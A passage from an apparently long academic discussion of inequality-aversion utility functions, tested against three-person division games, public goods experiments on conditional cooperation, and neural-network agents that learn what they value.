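| Ey | 21, 9, 3 | 17, 9, 4 | 13, 9, 5 | C | C | C | C | 40%, 23%, 37% |
| N | 16, 8, 5 | 13, 8, 3 | 10, 8, 1 | C | B | A | A | 70%, 27%, 3% |
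| R | 11, 12, 2 | 8, 12, 3 | 5, 12, 4 | A | A | C | C | 27%, 20%, 53% |
| P | 14, 4, 5 | 11, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 7 | C | C | No difference | C | 60%, 7%, 33% |

Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts choices well in game Fx, where the division it predicts also gives the most to the worst-off person and has the highest total. It does badly in game N, where it predicts division C. Person 1's lead over person 2 is 2 marks in C, compared with 8 in A, but persons 1 and 3 both get fewer marks than in A. Only one student in 30 chose C. In a variation where person 2 received 7 marks in A and 9 in C, 77% still chose A, giving up 2 marks so that both of the others had more.

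Charness and Rabin's function explains most of these choices if people differ in δ. In game Ex, moving from A to C gives the poorest person 2 marks more and reduces the total by 6, so a person chooses C if δ is above 0.75. In game R, the same gain for the poorest person reduces the total by 4, so δ only needs to be above 0.67. As expected, more students chose C in game R. But the function does not easily explain why some students chose the middle option in Ex, since only someone with δ at exactly 0.75 could choose it.

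In every game where the smallest payoff varies, the division with the lowest Gini coefficient also gives the worst-off person the most. A modeller could therefore mistake concern for the poorest person for a dislike of inequality across the group. Only game P separates the two motives, because person 2 is the poorest in all three divisions. In that game, 60% of the students chose the division with the highest total and 33% chose the one with the lowest inequality.

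The four-part function can produce both choices in game P. A person with fa = 1 and no targets chooses C. If the same person also wants the others to average at least 65% of the maximum payoff (al = 0.65), they choose A, because only A meets the target. In this model, the difference between the two groups of students therefore comes from altruism, even if both groups care equally about fairness.

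Engelmann and Strobel also analysed all the games together. An extra mark for the worst-off person made the odds that students would choose a division about 1.5 times as high, and an extra mark in the total made them about 1.2 times as high. Neither envy nor guilt added significantly to the explanation. But when Engelmann and Strobel left out the worst-off person's payoff, Fehr and Schmidt's measure of inequality seemed to matter a great deal.

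### The dispute over economics students

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that economics students are unusual because they chose their subject and learn early in their degree that a large total is desirable. Fehr and colleagues repeated games Ey and P with several groups in Munich and Zurich. "Economics" in the table includes business administration.

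| Group | People | Game Ey: highest total | Game Ey: most equal | Game P: highest total | Game P: most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 66% | 23% | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 27% | 58% | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Law and medical students and bank staff, Zurich | 162 | 38% | 48% | 33% | 52% |
| Other students, Zurich | 36 | – | – | 22% | 56% |

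Across these samples, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the most equal division, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to do so. Political views made no difference. Among people outside economics, the most equal division was the most common choice, but more than a quarter chose the highest total in game P.

Fehr and colleagues also objected to the statistics. In these games, the measures of envy, guilt, own payoff and total payoff are related by an equation, so the analysis has to leave one out. If it leaves out guilt instead of own payoff, total payoff is no longer statistically significant.

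Engelmann and Strobel (2007) answer in their later survey, *Preferences over Income Distributions*, that their students were in the second or third week of their first year. Teaching could hardly have changed their preferences by then, although people who prefer larger totals may be more likely to study economics. Charness and Rabin also found strong support for their function in sessions at Berkeley without economics students. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the differences between groups are too inconsistent to justify dismissing concern for the total among people who don't study economics.

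Fehr and colleagues also argued that people care less about the total when they see each other as opponents. When economics students played an ultimatum game first, the share choosing the highest total fell by 25 percentage points in game Ey and by 15 in game P. But Martin von der Twer found no fall in a similar experiment, so this effect is uncertain.

Linda Kamas and Anne Preston looked for consistent types by giving each person ten three-player games. According to the survey, 27% consistently chose as if they disliked inequality, 25% as if they cared about the total and the worst-off, and 14% as if they were selfish. The remaining third fitted none of these descriptions. Of the women, 38% were in the inequality-averse group, compared with 10% of the men. Most of the economics students were men, which seems to explain much of the difference between economics students and other students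 in that study. But the difference Fehr and colleagues found remained after they allowed for gender.

Modelling fairness as concern for the single worst-off person also looks too simple for larger groups. When James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj ran games with four players, few people helped the poorest player at a high cost to the second poorest. In groups of 12 who had earned their money, Elisabet Rutström and Melonie Williams found that all but one person chose the division that paid them most. An equal division was available, and it would have cost those in the second-highest income group only a sixth of their payoff. Results from three students dividing a few marks may therefore be of little use for modelling agents in a simulated city.

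### Two costs of the Gini coefficient

The first drawback of a Gini term is that it can make people prefer an outcome in which everybody is poorer. Suppose three people can have either 50, 40 and 30 points, or 10 points each. The Gini coefficient is 0.11 in the first outcome and 0 in the second. The table shows how high fa has to be for each person to prefer the second outcome, assuming that 50 is the maximum payoff and nobody has any targets.

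| Payoff in the unequal outcome | Prefers 10 points each if fa is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.78 |

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the person with 50 points would never agree to this, because guilt is below 1, which keeps their utility above 35. The person with 30 points would agree only if their envy were above 1.33. Few real people seem willing to make themselves poorer for equality. Mariana Blanco and colleagues asked 72 people to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for another person, and equal amounts for both. Only two preferred equality even when both got nothing.

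A self-interest target can prevent such choices in the four-part function. If the person with 40 points wants at least half of the maximum payoff, the equal outcome receives a penalty of 3, which no value of fa could offset. The modeller then has to rely on self-interest to correct the fairness term.

The Gini coefficient is less prone to this problem than a measure based only on gaps, because it divides by the average payoff. In game N, the gaps between the three people add up to 22 marks in division A and 18 in division C. But the total payoff is a third lower in C, so the Gini coefficient is 0.32 there, compared with 0.25 in A. A person who wants a low Gini coefficient would choose A, as most students did, while Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts C.

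The second drawback is that the coefficient does not depend on who holds which payoff. Someone with fa = 1 and no targets is indifferent between having 50, 40 or 30 points if the other two people have the remaining amounts. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, with envy of 0.6 and guilt of 0.3, the same three positions have utilities of 45.5, 35.5 and 21. Moving from the top to the bottom lowers this person's utility by 24.5, more than the 20 points they lose, because they dislike being behind more than being ahead.

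The coefficient can also stay the same when the poorest person gets less. With three people, it equals 2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) / (3 × total). Payoffs of 12, 6 and 3 have the same total and range as payoffs of 11, 8 and 2, so both sets have a Gini coefficient of 0.29, but the poorest person gets a third less in the second set. Someone who cares about the worst-off would prefer the first set, but the fairness term cannot represent that preference.

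### How common and how stable inequality aversion is

Nunnari and Pozzi compiled the largest summary of estimates, collecting 289 from 40 articles published between 1999 and 2022. Giving more weight to precise estimates, they put average envy at 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and average guilt at 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40). A responder with average envy would refuse offers below 24% of the money, and a dictator with average guilt would give nothing.

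The estimates behind these averages vary widely. About 40% of the envy estimates are zero or negative, which contradicts the assumption that people dislike having less than others. The median envy estimate is only 0.12. Envy exceeds guilt in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, and the two are uncorrelated. If envy and guilt vary separately, one fairness parameter cannot represent both.

Many of these estimates describe a whole group of participants, so they do not show how many individuals dislike inequality. Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in their review, *Social Preferences: Fundamental Characteristics and Economic Consequences*, that a considerable majority of the broader population is inequality averse or altruistic, while a minority is mainly selfish. This supports including both inequality aversion and altruism in a utility function, but the size of each group depends on how researchers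 separate the groups. Engelmann and Strobel's games show that the same choice can come from a dislike of inequality or from concern for the poorest.

In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested whether people respond to a change in who is ahead. In a trust game, one player decides whether to trust a second, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. When Stringhi doubled the first player's initial money, the proportion of second players who shared fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. Inequality aversion predicts this fall, because sharing with a richer person leaves the second player further behind.

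People's inequality aversion is not very consistent across situations. Nunnari and Pozzi found higher envy and lower guilt in games where players respond to each other than in tasks where one person decides alone. Kamas and Preston found that, among people who always chose as if they disliked inequality, about three quarters made choices that implied more envy than guilt in some games and more guilt than envy in others. Blanco and colleagues tested the same people in several games and found little support for assigning each person a single set of envy and guilt values.

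Frei and colleagues' four-year study is better evidence of stability over time, but only for social preferences in general. The slider test barely separates people who want equality from people who want a large total payoff, so a stable score doesn't necessarily mean a stable dislike of inequality.

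## What the function predicts in a public goods game

Jäger and Reisinger tested the four-part function against a single experiment. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. We can derive the function's predictions from its equations by algebra, so we can compare them with the students' answers without running a simulation.

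### A contribution for every average

The experiment used groups of four, an endowment of 20 units and a marginal return of 0.4. Each of the 44 students, none of them studying economics, made two decisions without knowing what the others had done. They first chose how much to contribute. They then filled in a 21-row table of what they would give if the other three gave 0 on average, 1 on average, and so on up to 20.

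Both decisions could affect the students' earnings. A roll of a four-sided die determined which member of each group would contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8, the average was 6, so the fourth student gave the amount they had written in the row for 6. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

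A selfish student who understands the game writes 0 in every row. Most did not.

| Type | Students | Entries in the table | Average ordinary contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | Rise as others give more | 8.4 |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Always 0 | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 6 (14%) | Close to the others' average up to about 10, then falling | 9.0 |
| Others | 3 (7%) | One always gave 1, two had no clear pattern | 12.7 |

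Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and 11.9% of this group's entries were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues use this bias to explain why contributions fall in repeated games, since the average keeps shrinking if people give slightly less than the last average.

The free riders' ordinary contributions are odd because a selfish student would lose money by giving in the hope that the fourth player would respond. Even if the fourth player matches the average exactly, each extra unit the student gives raises that player's contribution by only a third of a unit, so the student gets back 0.4 + 0.4/3 = 0.53 units.

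Later studies mostly found the same types. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. *Measuring conditional cooperation* (Herrmann and Thöni, 2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia, but the other types were distributed differently.

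The share of each type also depends on how the types are defined. Researchers usually count anyone whose contributions are clearly correlated with the others' as a conditional cooperator, even if that person gives only a tenth as much. By that rule, 80.4% of the 265 people in a Hungarian online survey were conditional cooperators, 6.8% were free riders and 0.7% were hump-shaped. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), which reports the survey, proposes calling people who consistently give less than others "conditional free riders". Respondents were not paid, which may have made generous answers easier.

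### How two targets produce a hump

We can treat each row of the table as a best response, the contribution that gives a person the highest utility when the others give that average. *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by 'Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium'* provides some evidence for this reading. Wolff used such tables to work out which contributions would be best responses to one another. Wolff's predictions fit the contributions in eight other data sets better than those of Fehr and Schmidt's model or pure selfishness did.

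Suppose a player gives c and the other three give a on average. With a marginal return of 0.4,

own payoff = 20 − 0.6c + 1.2a  
others' average payoff = 20 + 0.2a + 0.4c

For hump-shaped contributors, Jäger and Reisinger set self-interest and altruism to 0.5 and the other values to 0. The largest possible payoff is 44 units, which a player gets by giving nothing while the others give everything. This agent therefore aims for half of that, 22 units, both for itself and for the others on average. To reach its own target, it can give at most 2a − 3.3, where a is the others' average contribution, and for the others to reach theirs, it must give at least 5 − 0.5a.

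The best response is the smaller of these two amounts, or 0 if either is negative. The agent stops giving once the others have enough, because giving more would reduce its reward. It also stops once it has 22 left, because giving another unit would add 0.6 to its own shortfall and remove only 0.4 from theirs.

When the others give little, the agent's own target limits its contribution. Each extra unit they give brings the agent 1.2 units, enough for it to give two more units itself. When they give more, their target becomes the limit, and each extra unit they give reduces what they need from the agent by half a unit. The agent's contribution therefore follows a very small hump, peaking at 3.3 when the others give 3.3 and returning to 0 when they give 10.

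The real hump-shaped contributors peaked at about 10, and *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?* reports the same peak for simulated agents. The function can produce this peak only if we count payoffs from a different starting point.

### Where to put zero

If only gains above the endowment count as payoff, a player who gives nothing in a group of non-givers has a payoff of 0, not 20. Each player gains 12 when all four give everything. If we divide gains by 12, a target of 0.5 means a gain of 6, or 26 units in total. The limits become 2a − 10 and 15 − 0.5a. The agent now gives nothing until the others average 5, gives the most, 10, when they give 10, and still gives 5 when they give 20.

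Another option is to count from the worst possible payoff, which is 8 units for someone who gives everything while the others give nothing. The midpoint between 8 and the maximum of 44 is also 26, so the hump is the same. In general, the peak is where everybody gives the same amount and just reaches the target.

The starting point also changes the predictions for conditional cooperators, whom Jäger and Reisinger represent with a conformity target of 0.8 and no other values. Such an agent gives the smallest amount that brings the others' average up to 80% of its own payoff. Counting from 0, the condition is

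20 + 0.2a + 0.4c = 0.8 × (20 − 0.6c + 1.2a)

and the solution is c = 0.86a − 4.5, or 0 when this is negative. If we count only gains, both 20s disappear and the agent gives 0.86a. The next table shows the best responses for all three starting points.

| Others' average | Two targets, from 0 | Two targets, from 8 or 20 | Conformity, from 0 | Conformity, from 8 | Conformity, from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
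| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 12.7 | 14.5 | 17.3 |

Including the endowment brings the ratio closer to 1. Suppose the others each give 5 units and the agent gives nothing. The agent then has 26 units and the others have 21 each, a ratio of 0.81, so the agent has met its target. If only gains are counted, the agent has 6 and the others have 1 each, a ratio of 0.17.

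The last column describes most conditional cooperators best, since they gave slightly less than the others at every level. Changing the conformity value changes the slope. On gains, an agent with a target of 0.5 gives 57% of what the others give, and an agent with a target of 1 matches them exactly. One parameter therefore covers both a strong selfish bias and exact matching. If we count from 0, the agent with a target of 0.5 never gives anything.

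Average contributions support the same conclusion. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, a later study with the same 21 rows, 43.6% of participants were conditional cooperators and 24.8% were free riders. The table compares their average contributions with those of a population that has the 2001 shares of each type and the values Jäger and Reisinger chose, at a marginal return of 0.4.

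| Others' average | Average contribution in the study | Predicted, from 0 | Predicted, from 8 | Predicted, from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

The function comes close to these averages without any fitting if it uses the right starting point. But when the others give 10, it predicts only about a third of the actual contribution if it uses the starting point in its definition.

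### The return in the original test

Jäger and Reisinger say they used the same values as the experiment, but their formula multiplies the common fund by 1.4, which gives a marginal return of 0.35 with four players. Fischbacher and colleagues used a marginal return of 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6.

The lower return makes the hump even smaller if we count from 0, with a peak of 1.25. The lower return also helps show which starting point could lie behind the published results. With self-interest at 0.5, Jäger and Reisinger found free riding at low altruism, a hump at medium altruism and conditional cooperation at high altruism, over a range from 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows the exact best responses at a return of 0.35, where the worst possible payoff is 7.

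| Altruism | Counting from 0 | Counting from the worst payoff | Counting from the endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Always 0 | Peak of 1.1, then 0 | Peak of 7.9, falling to 6.3 |
| 0.5 | Peak of 1.25, then 0 | Peak of 10, falling to 8.6 | Peak of 10, falling to 8.6 |
| 0.6 | Peak of 12.0, falling to 10.3 | Peak of 18.9, falling to 18.3 | Peak of 12.1, falling to 10.9 |

Only the middle column comes close to all three results. Jäger and Reisinger define payoffs as shares of the maximum and do not mention subtracting the worst payoff, so I infer that step from their results.

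### A hump from fairness alone

Even with the better starting points, two targets do not reproduce the rising side of the hump. The agent gives nothing until the others give 5, then gives two more units for each additional unit they give. Real people with hump-shaped contributions stayed close to the others' average from the start.

The altruism target alone predicts behaviour less well. Counting from 0, an agent with altruism of 0.5 and no other values gives 5 when the others give nothing, and less as they give more. Few people do this. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* reports none among its 265 respondents and cites earlier studies that found 2 in 72 and 6 in 36.

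The fairness term fits the hump much better, although Jäger and Reisinger did not use it for this purpose. Take an agent without targets, and suppose the others all give the same amount a. The agent's lead over each of them is a − c, and the total payoff is 80 + 1.8a + 0.6c, so the Gini coefficient is

G = 0.75 × (a − c) / (80 + 1.8a + 0.6c)

The agent chooses its contribution c to maximise fa × (1 − G) + (1 − fa) × own payoff / 44. Giving one more unit always costs it 0.6 units. The benefit is a lower Gini coefficient G, but the reduction is smaller when the group is richer, because the coefficient divides by the average payoff. As the others give more, equality therefore becomes less valuable to the agent relative to its own money, and at some point it stops matching their contributions.

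| Others' average | fa below 0.59 | fa = 0.65 | fa of 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With fa = 0.65, the agent matches the others' contributions up to 9.2 and then gives less and less as theirs rise further, almost exactly as Fischbacher and colleagues describe. Varying this one parameter thus produces free riders, hump-shaped contributors and exact matchers without any targets. It does not produce the most common type, someone who gives slightly less than the others at every level. The conformity target still describes that type better.

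The function produces a hump only for a narrow range of fa, from about 0.59 to 0.70, and this range would shift with the starting point. A modeller who fitted fairness values to these tables also could not tell a person with fa = 0.75 from one with fa = 1, because both always match.

### Inequity aversion and linear altruism

Fehr and Schmidt's model does not need a starting point, because it subtracts payoffs instead of dividing them. If the others again all give a, a player who gives a smaller amount c has a lead of a − c over each of them. Giving one more unit costs the player 0.6 and reduces the lead by 1, so the player matches the others if the guilt parameter is above 0.6 and gives nothing if it is below. Nobody gives more than the others, because that would cost money and create envy.

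The model can therefore describe free riders and exact matchers, but not the larger group in between or a hump-shaped pattern of giving. In the mix of people that Fehr and Schmidt proposed, the 40% with the most guilt have a guilt parameter of exactly 0.6, which leaves them indifferent between giving nothing and matching. At the return of 0.35 in Jäger and Reisinger's simulation, the threshold is 0.65, so nobody in that mix would give anything.

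If the others give different amounts, the model predicts that a person never gives more than the lowest of them. Giving more would leave the person with less than the lowest contributor, and envy, which is at least as strong as guilt, would offset most of the benefit. A single free rider should then stop everyone else from giving. But Bardsley and Sausgruber found no significant difference in giving when they added a free rider and kept the average the same.

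Linear altruism predicts that each person will give everything or nothing, whatever the others do, so each would write either 20 in every row or 0 in every row. None of the 44 students wrote 20 in every row.

### Changing the return

A utility function should also predict how people respond when giving becomes cheaper. Zelmer's meta-analysis found that groups contribute more when the marginal return is higher. Fehr and Schmidt's threshold for guilt fits this finding, because it is 1 minus the return and so falls as the return rises. The four-part function's fairness term also predicts higher contributions, but its conformity term does not.

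| Marginal return | Conformity of 0.8, counting gains: share of the others' contribution | Fairness of 0.65, counting from 0: matches the others up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 91% | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 14.8 |

A higher return raises everyone's payoff, so the same gap between players is a smaller proportion of it. The conformist can then fall further behind the others' contributions and still meet the target.

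The problem is worst when contributing loses the group money. At a return of 0.2, the group of four loses 0.2 units for each unit contributed. If the others give everything, an agent with a conformity target of 0.8, counting from 0, gives 16.2 units, more than the 12.7 it gives at a return of 0.4. The agent with fa = 0.65 gives nothing. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, found that conditional cooperators match contributions only when doing so makes the group better off.

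Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, gave the same people different incentives to cooperate. In their two-player game, the second player learns whether the first has cooperated and then decides whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 500 points. If only the first cooperates, the second gets 600 or 800 points and the first gets between 20 and 180. The 138 participants, all American online workers, made choices for eight versions of the game.

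Only 26% of people used the same strategy as second player in every version. Half of them always defected and half always returned cooperation. The others changed their strategy with the payoffs. They cooperated less when defecting would gain them more, and more when defecting would hurt the first player more. Distributional models such as Fehr and Schmidt's predict both effects.

An agent with a conformity target of 0.8 would reciprocate cooperation in all eight versions, because defecting never leaves the first player with more than 30% of the second player's payoff. An agent with a lower target can change its choice between versions, but in the wrong direction. If defecting leaves the first player with 180 points, raising the second player's reward for defecting from 600 to 800 reduces the ratio of their payoffs from 0.30 to 0.225, which increases the conformity penalty. An agent with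 a target of 0.29 therefore defects for 600 points but cooperates when it could get 800.

A label such as "conditional cooperator" may therefore describe a person in only one game. Gächter and colleagues note that Thöni and Volk found similar shares of conditional cooperators in experiments with different returns and group sizes. The shares could stay similar even if individuals changed type from one game to another.

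### Do contributors understand the game?

All these comparisons assume that the entries in the table express preferences. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) challenged this assumption in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play with computers. Participants divided into the same behavioural types as when people play with humans, even though computers cannot benefit from money or care about fairness.

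In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) repeated the test with 616 people in Lausanne, using the same group size, endowment and return as the 2001 experiment. Before playing with each other, participants played one round with computers that chose at random. The participants knew their choice would not affect anybody else's earnings, yet 82% contributed and the average contribution was 8.2 units out of 20.

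After participants had played nine rounds with real people, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked them whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. The correct answer is no, since giving nothing always earns the most. Only 25% said no, while 53% said yes and 19% said sometimes. These shares resemble the usual shares of free riders and conditional cooperators. A player who is only trying to make money might fill in the table like a conditional cooperator if they wrongly believe that the most profitable contribution rises with what the others give.

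In the rounds with real people, some groups saw only what the others had contributed, some saw only their own earnings and some saw both. Anyone who understands the game can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so also seeing the earnings should not have made a difference. Contributions fell by 1.9 percentage points a round in groups that saw only contributions and by 3.6 points in groups that saw only earnings. They also fell faster in groups that saw both than in groups that saw only contributions. People seem to have been learning how to earn more, although contributions fell somewhat even without any information.

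Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, had earlier also compared play with humans and computers, and attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion. They acknowledge that people might give in the computer game to save the experimenter money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data suggest that people do not always give to computers because of the mistake their question tests for. Of the 153 people who answered it correctly, 105 had contributed to the computers in the first round.

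Their survey of motives also leaves room for explanations other than selfishness. When asked what best described their aim with real people, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 6% making more than others. But 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes and 12% earning as much as possible for the group, even at their own expense. Such answers are easy to give even if untrue, though an embarrassing answer such as the first is perhaps more credible than a flattering one.

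In 2024, Guangrong Wang and colleagues argued that thorough instructions remove most of the confusion. Their participants had to pass a quiz before starting. When then asked how much to contribute to maximise their own earnings if the others gave 30 units in total, only 2.5% to 4% answered incorrectly. A critique, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), points out that 74% of participants in one of the two studies still failed the more general question about whether the best contribution depends on the others. It also cites an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40% answered a question like Wang's incorrectly after passing a quiz.

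In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang's team ran no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that its participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answer that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

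Other evidence limits how much confusion can explain. According to *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, Granulo and colleagues told participants that giving nothing was best for them and giving everything was best for the group, and contributions stayed the same. In the Hungarian survey, 55% of the 138 people who calculated two example payoffs correctly matched the others exactly, compared with 43% of all respondents. However, people who can calculate a payoff may not see which strategy pays most. All 44 students in the 2001 experiment had also passed ten control questions. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, compared the standard game with one in which players had very limited information, and concluded that simple learning cannot produce the changes in contributions usually attributed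 to conditional cooperators.

Preferences and mistakes therefore probably both contribute to the tables, though nobody has settled the proportions. A good match is thus weak evidence that the four-part function's values are right. A conformity target of 0.8 reproduces the choices of someone who dislikes being ahead and of someone who has misread the incentives, but the second person would stop giving after learning which choice earns the most. To tell them apart, a modeller could fit the function to contributions people make when they play with computers instead of other people. Any conformity, altruism or fairness in that fit would be a sign of error or habit, because no other person's payoff is at stake.

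### Why hump-shaped giving might persist

Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, put hump-shaped contributors at about 10% of participants across samples. Researchers have often treated this pattern as noise, but it has appeared in several countries and in a field study of forest management in rural Ethiopia. Otsubo and colleagues simulated competing strategies to ask whether the pattern could survive because it benefits those who follow it.

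Their agents followed one of four strategies: always give everything, never give, match the others, or match the others up to about half of the maximum and then give less. In each generation, 250 groups played a public goods game, and strategies that earned more left more offspring. Group size varied from 3 to 16, and the common fund ranged from one where every contribution added the same amount to one that produced almost nothing until contributions reached a threshold, as in a hunt that fails unless enough people take part.

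In groups of four with a fairly steep threshold, about 96% of agents became conditional cooperators. In groups of 12, 56% of agents were hump-shaped and 23% always gave. In groups of 16, agents who never gave became the most common type, and cooperation fell to about 5%. Overall, hump-shaped agents did best in groups of about 7 to 13 with a steep threshold.

Hump-shaped agents save money by giving less when others already give enough. A group of only hump-shaped agents never passes the threshold, but it does if one of them is replaced by an agent who always gives. That agent can gain more from the fund's success than it spends. As hump-shaped agents and unconditional givers become established together, agents who never give can no longer spread. When Otsubo and colleagues removed the hump-shaped strategy, non-givers took over in groups of nine or more.

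This explains how such a habit could survive, but it fits the laboratory evidence only loosely. The 2001 experiment used groups of four and a fund without a threshold. The simulation favours conditional cooperators under those conditions, so people would have to bring the habit from larger groups where thresholds matter. The simulation also relies on a sizeable minority who always give everything, but Thöni and Volk found that unconditional giving is very rare.

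The simulation and the utility function could both be right, because they explain different things. A person might have a fairness value of 0.65 because people with such preferences did well in groups that hunted or managed forests together. But the two accounts suggest different experiments. If people cut back because a threshold has been passed, moving the threshold should move the peak of the hump. If they cut back because inequality matters less to them in a richer group, changing the return should move the peak, even if the fund has no threshold.

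## Simulated agents that learn what they value

Jäger and Reisinger's simulated players never see the formula for the four-part utility function, so they cannot work out the best contribution by algebra, as anyone who knew it could. They have to learn from experience which contributions raise their utility.

### From a formula to a choice

The procedure in *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?* has four phases. In the first, the modeller decides what agents can observe and do, and chooses their utility function. In the public goods game, an agent observes the other players' average contribution and contributes between 0 and 20 units.

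The agents then play at random. After each game, an agent records what it observed, what it did and how much utility followed. Suppose an agent has a conformity target of 0.8 and no other values. With Jäger and Reisinger's marginal return of 0.35 and payoffs counted from zero, its records might include these:

| Others' average | Own contribution | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.65 |
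| 8 | 12 | 0.50 |

In the third phase, each agent trains a neural network on its own records. The network has one layer of 100 artificial neurons between input and output. It predicts the utility from the others' average and a possible contribution. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the predictions fit the records.

Finally, the agent uses the network to predict the utility of every possible contribution and picks the one with the highest prediction. If the predictions are accurate, the agent in the table gives about 3 units when the others average 8.

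Random play is enough here because it produces every combination of contributions. But in Sugarscape, agents that act at random never reach the situations that matter most. Jäger therefore had agents repeat the second and third phases, choosing actions with their partly trained networks instead of at random.

In Jäger's first version, described in *Replacing Rules by Neural Networks*, the network only sorted actions into good and bad. Jäger thought that in many systems it was unjustified to assume that agents can quantify their own utility. The agents in the public goods game, however, predict their utility as a number.

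### The simulated contributions

In the altruism test described earlier, Jäger and Reisinger averaged the contributions of ten agents with identical values at each level of altruism. Changing that parameter alone by 0.2 was enough to produce all three main types in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment.

They then chose values by hand for a population that matched the experiment in size and in the share of each type. Hump-shaped agents and conditional cooperators had the values given earlier, while free riders had a self-interest of 1 and no other values. The peak of the hump and the highest contributions of the conditional cooperators and of the whole population were all close to the real ones.

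This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Jäger and Reisinger judged it mainly by comparing two graphs and had already seen which values produce which pattern. Copying the shares from the experiment also fixes much of the overall average, since 30% of the agents give nothing regardless of what the others do.

A modeller could match the data just as well with three rules: give nothing, give slightly less than the others, or match them up to 10 and then give less. Jäger and Reisinger accept that their method has no real benefit when the rules are this easy to write down. A utility function is more useful than rules if the same values also predict what people do when the game changes. Jäger and Reisinger tested only one game and write that more testing is necessary.

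### The accuracy cut-off

Jäger and Reisinger stopped training when the network's predictions were 99% accurate, because people do not understand their own utility exactly. They did not base this figure on evidence about people, but they report that results look similar with any cut-off from 95% to 99.9%. In the 2019 version, Jäger stopped training when accuracy no longer improved, even if it had reached only 60%.

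Even a 99% accuracy cut-off can leave large errors in contributions. For a network that predicts a number, accuracy usually means the share of the number's variance that the predictions explain. If it means that here, and the agent's utility has a standard deviation of about 1 during random play, the typical error in predicted utility at the cut-off is about 0.1.

Once the agent in the table has met its conformity target, each extra unit it gives lowers its utility by only 0.65/41, or about 0.016. An error of 0.1 is therefore as large as the effect of giving six more units. Each unit short of the target lowers its utility by almost 0.3. The network can therefore detect the harm of giving too little far more easily than the harm of giving too much.

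This asymmetry may explain why the agents give somewhat more than the minimum that would meet the target, which Jäger and Reisinger describe as a form of risk aversion. A network that smooths out the bend in utility at the target will tend to put the highest point on the gentler side, above the target. The agents would then give more because of the size of λ and their prediction errors, not because of risk aversion.

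A modeller who fitted this system to real contributions would have trouble separating errors from preferences. An agent with a low conformity target and a poorly trained network could give as much as one with a higher target and an accurate network.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Jäger and Reisinger compared their method with what they call strict reinforcement learning, in which agents know the utility function, have all the information they need and train until their predictions are perfect. They simulated four agents with a conformity target of 0.8 under each method. Under strict reinforcement learning, all four agents behaved identically and gave the smallest amount that met the target. Under Jäger and Reisinger's method, the agents gave different amounts, a result the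 two researchers consider more realistic.

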